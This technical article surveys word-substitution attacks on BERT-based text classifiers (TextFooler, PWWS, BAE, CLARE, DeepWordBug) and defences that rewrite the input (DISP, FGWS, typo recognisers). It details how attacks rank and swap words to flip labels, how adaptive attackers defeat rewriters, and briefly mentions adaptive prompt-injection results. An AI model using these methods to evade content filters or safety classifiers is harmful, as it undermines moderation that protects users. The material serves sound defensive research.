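# Defending text classifiers by rewriting their input: word substitution, round-trip translation and how they fail

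## How word-level attacks work and what a rewriting defence tries to undo

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, world news or sport. It computes a probability for each possible label and returns the most probable one. Developers build a classifier by training a model on thousands of texts that people have labelled, adjusting it until its labels mostly match theirs. Many start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and train it further for their own task. Companies use classifiers to filter mail and screen comments, so some people have a reason to want them to fail.

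An adversarial example is a text altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The alteration is meant to preserve the text's meaning, though human readers do not always agree that it does. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example in which a BERT-based classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" was changed to "spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

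One family of defences rewrites each incoming text before it reaches the classifier. The rewriting has to undo different changes depending on how the attacker altered the text.

### How an attacker picks the words

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. An attacker can't do this with text, because there is no word halfway between "good" and "great" and a reader can see any change. Attacking text is therefore a search in which the attacker tries a change, checks how the classifier responds, and tries another.

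Most of these attacks are "black-box": the attacker can submit texts and see the output but cannot inspect the model. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the real example of Google's Perspective API, an online service that scores comments for toxicity. Anyone can query it, but the model is on Google's servers. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker also has the model's parameters.

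Morris and colleagues break every attack into four parts: a goal (usually to cause any wrong label), a way of generating changes, constraints on which changes are acceptable, and a search method. TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" example, has since become a standard test. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe how it works in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

The program first finds out which words matter. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. For a word w in a text x with correct label y, the importance score is

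I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)

If deleting a word is enough to change the label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's importance score. It then removes words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them breaks the grammar, and works through the remaining words from most to least important.

For each word, the program collects up to 50 near-synonyms using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It discards candidates with a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, compares the result with the original using an encoder that turns whole sentences into vectors, and discards those below a similarity threshold. If any remaining candidates change the classifier's label, the program keeps the one of those whose sentence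 is closest to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next word.

On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but TextFooler had to change 22% of the words. It needed an average of 1,134 queries per film review.

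Most of the attack's effect depends on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on a set of short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3%. With the ranking, it fell to 11.5%. Because the damage comes from a few words, a repair that happens to change them may be enough. But the classifier also relies most on those words, so a clumsy change to them can do as much harm as the attack did.

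Other attacks keep the same outline and swap the parts. Five names come up again and again in tests of defences:

- TextFooler takes its candidates from word vectors and ranks words by deleting them.
- PWWS, by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, swaps names for other names of the same type, and orders the changes by combining a word's importance with the damage its best substitute does.
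- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hides a word, or opens a gap beside it, and fills the space with the predictions of a masked language model, a model trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it.
- DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells the important words ("Team" becomes "Taem"), so that a classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats them as unknown.
- CLARE, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, also uses a masked language model, but it can replace a word, insert one or merge two at any position, so the text may grow or shrink.

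All the attacks except DeepWordBug work mainly with whole words. They are word-substitution attacks in the strict sense when they only swap words for synonyms or other plausible words.

How easily a substitution can be reversed depends a good deal on where the substitute came from. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that a spelling checker can catch many of DeepWordBug's typos. Synonyms chosen without regard to context often look odd. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "The restaurant service was poor", a word-by-word synonym search might replace "poor" with "broke", whereas a masked language model would propose a word that fits, such as "terrible". But in "the food was good", the model may well replace "good" with "bad", which fits the context but reverses the meaning, so BAE also needs a similarity filter.

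CLARE's output is smoother still. On AG News, it altered 6.1% of the words in its successful attacks, against 23.3% for TextFooler. Li and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model rates as less probable. The original news items scored 63, CLARE's versions 86 and TextFooler's 331. A repair that looks for out-of-place words therefore has many clues in TextFooler's output and far fewer in CLARE's.

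### What counts as a successful repair

Write F for the victim classifier (the model under attack), x for the original text, x′ for the attacked text and y for the true label. The attack has succeeded when F(x′) ≠ y. A reconstruction defence is a rewriting step D, placed in front of the classifier, whose goal is

F(D(x′)) = y

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) set this goal for their own rewriting model in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*. D doesn't have to recover the original wording. Any wording that the classifier labels correctly will do, including x itself if the classifier labelled it correctly before the attack.

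Gupta and colleagues also require D to leave a text unchanged if nobody has attacked it, so that D(x) = x. This is hard because texts aren't labelled as attacked or clean. A rewriter that changes enough words to undo most substitutions will also change some that the attacker never touched, while one cautious enough to avoid this will miss many of the substitutions.

The main alternative is to change the classifier instead of rewriting the text. Developers typically add attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data and retrain to find parameters that give F(x′) = y. In their survey, Goyal and colleagues find that most work on defences takes some version of this approach, while a smaller branch tries to identify and correct altered words.

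Retraining the classifier is a serious alternative to rewriting its input. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences on AG News, though none was a rewriter that tries to restore the text. An ordinary BERT classifier had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. Adding attacked texts to its training data raised that to 38.6%, and the best method, which trains on deliberately shifted word vectors, reached 51.5%. Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked texts that the classifier labels correctly, hardly changed. It was 94.5% for the ordinary classifier, 94.4% with attacked texts added and 95.1% with shifted word vectors.

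The main reason to rewrite the input is convenience, which can be decisive. Someone who rents a classifier through an online interface cannot retrain it. A rewriter can be placed in front of any model, and one rewriter might serve several.

### Four things that can happen to a text

Suppose a toy classifier labels film reviews by adding up word scores, with a total above zero meaning positive and anything else negative. The scores are superb +3, excellent +3, great +2, lovely +1, poor −1, harrowing −1, slow −2, unwatchable −3 and horrible −4. Every other word scores 0, including "exquisite", which appeared too rarely in the training reviews for the classifier to learn a score for it.

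The review "the plot was slow but the acting was superb" scores −2 for "slow" and +3 for "superb", so its total is +1 and the classifier correctly returns positive. To find the word to replace, an attacker deletes each word in turn. Only deleting "superb" lowers the total, to −2, so the attacker targets that word. Replacing it with "excellent" would leave the total at +1, but "lovely" lowers it to −1 and "exquisite" to −2, and either one flips the label.

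A rewriter now processes each text before the classifier does, replacing uncommon words with more common ones of similar meaning. The number after each text in the table is its total.

| Outcome | Text that arrives | Text after rewriting | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label restored | the plot was slow but the acting was exquisite (−2) | the plot was slow but the acting was excellent (+1) | positive |
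| Attack missed | the plot was slow but the acting was lovely (−1) | no change (−1) | positive |
| Clean text harmed | great music, unwatchable film (−1) | great music, poor film (+1) | negative |
| New error added | a harrowing and exquisite film (−1) | a horrible and excellent film (−1) | positive |

When the repair succeeds, the review contains "excellent" where the author wrote "superb", and the difference doesn't matter. The attack that uses "lovely" succeeds because "lovely" is an ordinary word, so the rewriter leaves it unchanged. The review that mentions the great music was not attacked, and the classifier labelled it correctly until the rewriter softened "unwatchable" to "poor".

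The harrowing film is the exception. The author wrote "a harrowing and superb film", and the attacker changed "superb". The rewriter repairs that word correctly but also changes "harrowing" to "horrible". Without the second change, the total would have been +2 and the label correct. Changing a word that the attacker left alone is an over-correction, and here it cancels the effect of the repair.

The missed attack and the added error can't be told apart by labels alone, since both are attacked texts that received the wrong label, but they call for opposite remedies. A rewriter that changes more words might catch "lovely", but it would also produce more contradictory reviews that call a film both horrible and excellent.

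### When rewriting everything pays

A rewriter that processes every text helps on the attacked ones and, as a rule, costs something on the rest. Suppose attackers have altered a share a of the incoming texts. The gain is the rise in accuracy on those texts, that is, restored accuracy (the share of attacked texts that the classifier labels correctly after rewriting) minus the share it labelled correctly without the defence. The loss is the fall in clean accuracy. Rewriting everything pays only when

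a × gain > (1 − a) × loss

which rearranges to a break-even share:

a > loss / (gain + loss)

If a rewriter raises accuracy by 40 percentage points on attacked texts and lowers it by 2 on clean ones, it improves overall accuracy only when more than 2/42 of the texts, or about 4.8%, are attacks. If 1% of 10,000 texts are attacks, the rewriter corrects 40 of the 100 attacked texts but adds a net 198 errors among the 9,900 clean ones. The service becomes less accurate overall, even though the rewriter looks excellent in a table of restored accuracy.

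The same calculation works for any defence. ASCC, one of the retraining methods that Li and colleagues tested on AG News, raised accuracy under TextFooler by 9.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points, so it breaks even when attacks make up 19.5% of the traffic. The best method in their comparison raised both figures, so it improves overall accuracy whatever the share of attacks.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but some may be worse than others. If letting one attack through is ten times as bad as mislabelling one innocent text, the gain counts ten times as much, and the break-even share in the invented case falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. A defence can also avoid part of the loss by rewriting only texts that look suspicious, if it can identify them.

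### Static and adaptive evaluation

The gain in that formula depends enormously on how one measures it. In a static evaluation, researchers run the attack once, against the undefended classifier, save the texts that fooled it, and then check how many of them the defence puts right. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker can query or model the defence while building the attack. (Some papers call this "targeted" evaluation. Others use "targeted" for an attack that aims at one particular wrong label.)

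Static figures, which measure accuracy on saved attack texts, can make a classifier look far more robust than it is. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a TextFooler attack on IMDB reviews that reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 3.48%. The researchers saved the attacked texts, then trained the same model again on the same data with no defence, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Two such models scored 76.64% and 76.23% on the saved texts, but only 1.64% and 2.46% when the researchers ran TextFooler afresh against each of them.

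A static test would have shown a 73-point gain from doing nothing. The attacked texts fit the quirks of one particular model so closely that almost any change stops them from working. Similarly, Jin and colleagues had found that BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that fooled one simple neural classifier.

When a defence changes the model at random, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from its particular design. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) reports a static test on Amazon reviews in which 33.48% of TextFooler's texts still fooled the defended model, a repair rate of about two thirds. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network, already repaired more than half of the texts, lowering the share that fooled the model from 100% to 46.56%.

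Rewriting disturbs the text instead of the model, but its measured success is very likely inflated in the same way. If an attacked text only just crosses the classifier's decision boundary, changing a few words will often move it back, whether or not the rewriter has identified any of the attacker's substitutions. One fix is to test on saved texts that are harder to reverse. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) kept only those that fooled three different models at once. This removes some of the texts that succeeded by chance, but the attacker still never gets to attack the defended classifier.

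The attack needs little change to adapt to a rewriter. The attacker sends each trial text through the whole system and watches F(D(x′)), the classifier's output on the rewritten text, instead of F(x′). The search then drops substitutions that the rewriter reverses, because they no longer lower the correct label's probability, and keeps those that survive rewriting and still lower it. The attacker doesn't need to understand the rewriter. A static test does not include this selection, so only an adaptive test can show what a determined attacker can do.

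A low attack success rate proves little about a defence unless the attacker tried hard. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences, mostly for image classifiers, and defeated all of them, even though the inventors of nearly all had run their own adaptive evaluations. One of the paper's recommendations is to include any pre-processing step in the attack.

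Results also depend on the attacker's budget, meaning how many words it can change and how many queries it can make. An attacker with no limit on either can rewrite the entire text, which isn't a useful test. Li and colleagues therefore allowed changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review, with no more than 50 queries per word of text. Gupta and colleagues set no limit on queries, so accuracies from the two studies are not comparable, even when the attack has the same name.

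A static test is still useful because it represents an attacker who replays old texts or doesn't know that a rewriter is there, and a defence that fails it can be rejected without the effort of an adaptive test. But the gap between the two kinds of test has not closed with newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues for adaptive testing of the defences around large language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Averaged over several defences on one model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

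## Finding altered words and predicting replacements from context

The toy rewriter that spoiled the review of the harrowing film replaced every uncommon word. A more selective rewriter looks for words that an attacker has altered and replaces only the words it flags, using the surrounding text to choose replacements. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) built such a system, called DISP, and described it in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*. They also measured how much accuracy DISP loses by missing altered words and how much it loses by choosing poor replacements.

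### Recovering misspelt words

A few months earlier, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) had tried a narrower version of the idea in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They placed a word recogniser in front of the classifier to correct typos. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and counts of the letters in between, ignoring their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. A neural network then reads the sentence in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position.

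The recogniser covers only 10,000 words, so it needs a fallback for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried keeping the word as written, passing it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing it with the neutral word "a". They tested these fallbacks on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, against an attacker who could change one letter inside one word. Without a defence, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Retraining on attacked texts raised accuracy only to 47.0%, while the recogniser with the "a" fallback raised it to 75.0%.

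The "a" fallback was the worst of the three at recovering words. It got 10.6% of them wrong, against 6.9% for the second recogniser, yet the second recogniser brought accuracy to only 73.0%. The "a" fallback protected the classifier better because it left the attacker fewer different inputs to try. Pruthi and colleagues' attacker tries every permitted typo with the recogniser in place, so each distinct output is another chance to fool the classifier. They define a recogniser's sensitivity as the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of typos tried. For BERT, sensitivity was 11.3% with the "a" fallback, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 30.3% when unknown words stayed as written.

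The "a" fallback also replaced some correctly spelt names, which lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 84% on 200 sentence pairs from a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, tested a stronger attacker that could put one typo in every word instead of one per sentence. Accuracy with the recogniser fell much further, to 53.2% on the film reviews, and averaged 35.3% over six tasks.

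The recogniser also depends on the altered word still resembling the original. If an attacker replaces "superb" with "lovely", there is no misspelling to correct, and any clue has to come from the rest of the sentence.

### How DISP repairs a text

DISP works on tokens, the units into which a language model splits text, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It repairs a text in four steps:

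1. **Flagging.** A BERT model, the discriminator, reads the whole text and produces a vector Tᵢ for each token i, which reflects both the token and its surroundings. A simple classifier on top computes a score w·Tᵢ + b for "altered" and another for "not altered", each with its own learned w and b, and assigns the label with the higher score.
2. **Masking.** For each flagged token, DISP takes the two tokens on either side and hides the flagged one.
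3. **Estimating.** A second BERT model reads this five-token window and produces a vector Gᵢ for the hidden position. Multiplying it by a learned matrix W gives eᵢ = GᵢW, an estimate of the missing word's vector, 300 numbers long.
4. **Searching.** DISP finds the word whose vector is closest to eᵢ and puts it in the text. A graph that links neighbouring vectors lets the search hop towards the target, so it doesn't have to compare eᵢ with every word in the vocabulary.

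In one of the paper's examples, an attacker changes "Old-form moviemaking at its best" to "Old-form moviemaking at its bet". A basic spelling checker would accept "bet" because it is a real word. DISP flags it, estimates a vector for the missing word from "at its ___", and recovers "best".

Zhou and colleagues trained the discriminator on texts they had altered, some by letter and some by word. To train the estimator, they slid the five-token window along ordinary text, hid the middle token each time, and minimised the squared distance between the estimated vector and the true one. They predicted a vector because picking the exact word takes a lot of training data, and they assumed that a word of similar meaning would be enough for the classifier. In another of their examples, DISP replaced the misspelling "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier labelled the review correctly.

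Minimising squared distance has a drawback, though. For a given context c, the estimate with the smallest expected error is an average of the vectors v(w) of all the words w that could fill the gap, weighted by their probability:

e(c) = Σ P(w | c) · v(w)

In "the food was ___", both "good" and "bad" are likely. The ideal estimate lies somewhere between their vectors, and the nearest word could be either of them or a different word. DISP hides the flagged word, even though it might have helped identify the original word.

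### Where the accuracy goes

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford reviews, with sentences averaging 19 words. They used three letter-level attacks and two word-level ones. Of the word-level attacks, the random attack substitutes any word ("moviemaking at its aggrandize"), and the embedding attack substitutes one of the ten words whose vectors are closest to the original's ("moviemaking at its way"). For each text, they made 50 altered versions and kept one that changed the undefended classifier's label. If none did, they kept the one that left the classifier least confident.

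Averaged over the five attacks, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 63.5%, and DISP restored it to 80.8%. The researchers then put the original word back at each position DISP had flagged. The table gives accuracy in each case, and the last column shows the share of altered words that DISP flagged.

| Attack on SST-2 | No defence | Spelling corrector | DISP | DISP's flags, true words | Altered words flagged |
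|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted | 65.0% | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 89% |
| Letter deleted | 65.4% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 88% |
| Letters swapped | 67.7% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 87% |
| Random word | 53.9% | 59.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% | 65% |
| Word with a close vector | 65.6% | 70.0% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 55% |
| Average | 63.5% | 78.2% | 80.8% | 84.3% | 77% |

When flagged words were replaced with the true words, average accuracy was 84.3%, so wrong replacements lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. This loss includes the effect of false alarms, where DISP flags an unaltered word and replaces it with a different one. False alarms do no harm in the true-word test because the flagged word is replaced with itself.

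The clean accuracy of 92.3% is another 8 points above 84.3%. Nearly all of this gap must come from altered words that the discriminator missed. If it had flagged every altered word in a text, restoring the true words would have recreated the original, and the classifier would have given it the same label as before the attack. Small technical differences, such as how the programs split words into tokens, may account for some of the rest.

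Typos and whole-word changes give clearly different results, which the averages don't show. Against typos, missed words and wrong replacements each account for a loss of about 4 to 6 points. Against the word-level attacks, missed words account for about 13 points and wrong replacements for only 1 or 2. Better word prediction would therefore help little against word substitution unless the discriminator also found more of the substitutes. These substitutes should be fairly easy to find, since they produce phrases that make no sense, such as "at its way". TextFooler's filtered synonyms produce fewer such signs of a change.

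DISP barely reduced accuracy on clean texts. On SST-2, its clean accuracy matched BERT's, so on these figures it improves overall accuracy at any share of attacks. On the IMDb reviews, which averaged 262 words in this test, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 7.4, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 6.7% of inputs are attacks. A version trained on IMDb reviews scored 80.1% on the attacked SST-2 texts, less than a point below the version trained on SST-2, so a developer may not need the classifier's own training data.

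But Zhou and colleagues measured all these gains in a static test, without rerunning the attack with DISP in place. Pruthi and colleagues' attacker searched for changes with the recogniser in place, so DISP's higher score (80.8% against 75.0%) does not show that it is the stronger defence.

On the task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, the attacks cut BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP restored it to 55.0%. These figures are hard to interpret because a typo or a random word can make a sentence unacceptable, so in many of these cases the classifier may have been right to change its label.

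### Restored labels without found words

Surprisingly, DISP recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost to the embedding attack on IMDb reviews, even though it detected few of the altered words. It flagged only 21% of them (its recall), and only 20% of the words it flagged had been altered (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.20. The attack lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 86.2%, and DISP raised it back to 93.5%.

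Finding altered words seems to have mattered little for restoring labels on this dataset. When the attacker inserted letters, DISP's F1 was much higher, at 0.65, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 93.1%.

Zhou and colleagues credit the length of the IMDb reviews, saying it gives DISP richer context for recovering words. That doesn't fit the design, because the estimator uses only two tokens on either side of the gap, however long the review is. Its typical error was also larger on IMDb than on SST-2 (0.103 against 0.044). The discriminator does use more context, but it too did worse on IMDb, with an overall F1 of 0.51 against 0.80 on SST-2.

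Length probably helps the classifier. A 262-word review usually expresses its opinion many times, so changing or badly repairing a few words rarely flips the label. The embedding attack lowered accuracy on IMDb by only 8 points. TextFooler, which selects words more carefully, lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy far more on reviews from the same source. Zhou and colleagues' attack had 50 tries per review and may have changed very little of each one. The example test set in their published code, *BERT Defender* by joey1993, has only one altered word per text.

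So the few reviews that flipped were probably close calls, and almost any further change could have flipped them back. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) provides direct evidence of this effect. Its defence replaces at most three words per text, starting with those that a masked language model predicts least well. It reversed 66% to 79% of successful TextFooler and PWWS attacks on news items and business reviews. In one news item, it replaced only three of the attacker's eight substitutions, leaving others such as "Keir" for "Kerr" and "Daren" for "Brian", and the classifier still returned to the correct label, sports.

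McDermott and colleagues also compared the attacks that the defence reversed with those it didn't. The defence worked mainly on texts that had only just crossed the decision boundary. For TextFooler on news items, the classifier's average loss before the repair was 1.28 for the reversed attacks and 2.24 for the others. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so these averages correspond to probabilities of about 28% and 11%.

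On IMDb, the altered words that flipped a label may also have been easier to spot than the 21% recall suggests, because that figure covers all the attacked reviews, most of which never flipped. Replacing the same number of words at random and counting how many labels return would help to settle this, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control. Without it, the 93.5% is weak evidence that DISP can find and repair substitutions in long texts.

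### Too little context, or the wrong context

DISP can find the altered word and still choose a bad replacement. In one of the paper's examples, "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it replaced the misspelt word with "that", and the classifier labelled a negative review positive. The estimator had almost no useful context, since the two tokens before the gap are probably "word" and a colon. A wider window wouldn't have helped much, because "delight" fits the full sentence just as well as "disappointment".

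A reader can tell that "disapponitment" means "disappointment", but DISP discards the misspelling when it masks the word. Running a spelling corrector before DISP raised average accuracy on SST-2 from 80.8% to 85.0% but lowered it on IMDb from 93.1% to 90.9%. The corrector changed far too many words in the long IMDb reviews. Under the insertion attack, it flagged about 22 unaltered words for every altered word it correctly flagged.

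The other failed repair involved three typos in one short review, "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior". DISP changed "painfulily" to "painfully", "funtny" to "silly" and "gbad" to "one". The review now contained the phrase "painfully silly", and the classifier labelled it negative, though its true label was positive. Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to the corrupted context. DISP estimates all the missing vectors from the attacked text before it replaces any words, so the word before "funtny" was still "painfulily" when DISP estimated its replacement.

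That explanation is plausible but untested. "Silly" would also fit after a correctly spelt "painfully", and DISP turned "bad" into "one" even though the words around it were intact. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022) provides separate evidence that damaged context makes prediction harder. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was better at predicting a hidden noun or verb from the original sentence than from a version with all the other nouns or verbs removed, although it still got some right without them.

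One remedy is to keep the evidence from the spelling and to improve the context step by step. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) do both in *BERT-Defense*. For each attacked word a, their system computes how likely each dictionary word w is from its spelling, then multiplies this by BERT's probability for w in the context c:

P(w | a, c) ∝ P(w | a) · P(w | c)

The system hides one position at a time and represents the other uncertain words by weighted averages of their candidates. Each pass updates the probabilities for the hidden position, and later passes use the improved context. This can work even when nearly every word is damaged. For example, the system turned "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" into "two large dogs rolling in the grass", though the original had "running in some grass".

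When Keller and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the spelling comparison reduced performance the most, because BERT often had too little intact context. The failed corrections also read smoothly. After a heavy attack, the method turned a headline that began "china gives us regulators access" into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". The method only helps when the altered word is spelled like the original. If an attacker has replaced "superb" with "lovely", comparing spellings leads to the wrong word.

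For whole-word substitutions, the substitute's meaning is a better clue to the original word than its spelling. McDermott and colleagues accept a predicted word only if its vector is close to that of the word it replaces, which stops the system from turning "good" into "bad" just because both fit the context. This check, which DISP lacks, works only if the attacker's word is still close in meaning to the original, and it can't handle a misspelling that has no vector.

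Altered words are still a problem for newer language models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly swapped letters in 10% of the words in maths problems and reading questions, then gave the altered text to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their detector found the damaged words with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, about as well as DISP did on SST-2. A dictionary-based corrector then restored the right word 67% to 70% of the time.

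This brought no significant gain in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and in one it made accuracy significantly worse. With 100 questions in each combination, the test could have missed small gains, but putting back the exact original tokens restored accuracy in full on the maths problems. Zhu and colleagues argue that a confident wrong correction does more harm than the typo it replaces, because a typo is a sign of an error, while a fluent wrong word changes the meaning unnoticed. Some damage can't be found at all, such as two swapped digits in a number, because the result is still a valid number.

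A system can also flag words without trying to repair them. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that uses a ready-made model to find words that look substituted, hides them, and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original label changes. If the change exceeds a threshold, the detector reports an attack. This takes two queries to the classifier and avoids the risk of a wrong replacement, but it doesn't supply a correct label for the attacked text.

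## Replacing rare words with common ones

DISP needs two BERT models to find and replace altered words, and still misses many whole-word substitutes. A defence based on word counts is much simpler and works better in some tests. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) showed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attackers' substitutes tend to be rarer than the words they replace. Their defence swaps rare words for common ones.

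### Why substitutes tend to be rare

Mozes and colleagues counted how often each word w occurs in the classifier's training texts and took the natural logarithm of the count, φ(w). They compared the words each attack removed with the words it inserted. The victim classifier was RoBERTa. Besides PWWS, they used a genetic attack, which alters a text over many rounds and keeps the most damaging versions, and a random attack, which swaps random words for random WordNet synonyms.

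The table gives the average φ for original words and for substitutes. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Dataset | Attack | Original words | Substitutes | d | d without unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
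| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

For PWWS on SST-2, these averages correspond to about 120 occurrences for a typical original word and 18 for a typical substitute. The last column leaves out substitutes that never occur in the training texts. This shrinks the effect on SST-2 by more than half, so much of the gap there comes from those unseen words.

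The random attack has the largest gap on both datasets, although it doesn't use the classifier. Attackers can end up with rare words without looking for them, because most synonyms of a common word are less common. Rarity is a useful clue to an attack, but it's a by-product of using a thesaurus, and an attacker may be able to avoid it.

### The replacement rule

The defence is called frequency-guided word substitution, or FGWS. It considers a word w for replacement only if φ(w) < δ, where δ is a frequency threshold. For each such word it collects a set of candidates S(w), which contains the word's WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours by word vector (six neighbours for IMDb, eight for SST-2). It picks the candidate that is most frequent in the training texts:

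w′ = argmax φ(v), over all v in S(w)

It makes the swap only if φ(w′) > φ(w). Unlike DISP, it ignores the surrounding sentence completely.

Applying this to every rare word turns the incoming text x into D(x), which the classifier can then label. FGWS can also work as a detector. Write ŷ for the label that the classifier gave to x. FGWS reports an attack when

P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | D(x)) > γ

FGWS flags a text as an attack if replacing the rare words lowers the classifier's confidence in the label it first assigned by more than γ. Mozes and colleagues chose δ by testing a range of values against a simple attack on held-out texts. They chose γ so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of the clean held-out texts.

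### From "impertinent odoriferous" back to "smart sweet"

RoBERTa labelled the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The PWWS attack changed "smart sweet" to "impertinent odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled the result negative with 56.3% confidence.

FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet". This recovered the original review exactly, so the label returned to positive. The probability of the negative label fell from 56.3% to 0.1%, and the detection rule compares this 56.2-point drop with γ.

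DISP turned the same text into "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". It changed "a", which the attacker had left alone, replaced "impertinent" with an unrelated word and left "odoriferous" in place. The label still returned to positive, at 79.3%, probably because the attack had only just succeeded.

The choice of attack helped FGWS here. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, so when FGWS looks up a substituted word in the same database, the original word is usually among the candidates.

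FGWS can correct the label without restoring the original word. In another review, "first good then bothersome", the genetic attack changed "bothersome" to "galling" and the label became positive. FGWS changed "galling" to "annoying", and RoBERTa labelled the result negative with 91.3% confidence, compared with 74.5% for the original wording.

### What the rule restores and what it costs

The first three columns of figures in this table show RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts. The last two show the true positive rate, which is the share of successful attacks that each system flagged.

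| Dataset and attack | No defence | DISP | FGWS | Flagged by DISP | Flagged by FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| IMDb, genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 57.0% |

The false positive rate, the share of clean texts flagged by mistake, was about the same for both systems. For FGWS it was 9.3% on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2.

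These results all come from a static test, in which almost any change to the text can restore some correct labels. Mozes and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing FGWS with a simpler method on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. PWWS cut the LSTM's accuracy on IMDb to 1.6%. Replacing only the words missing from the training texts, each with a random related word, raised accuracy to 17.3%, while FGWS raised it to 57.1%. Choosing common words helps, but FGWS can also replace more words than the simpler method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

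On clean texts, FGWS lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.8 points on SST-2 and 0.2 points on IMDb. For PWWS on SST-2, accuracy on attacked texts rose by 20.8 points, so the break-even share of attacks is

1.8 / (20.8 + 1.8) ≈ 8%

On IMDb the break-even share is about 0.6%. These shares are calculated from the figures in Mozes and colleagues' paper, which does not report them. The real break-even points are probably higher, because an adaptive attacker would reduce the gain.

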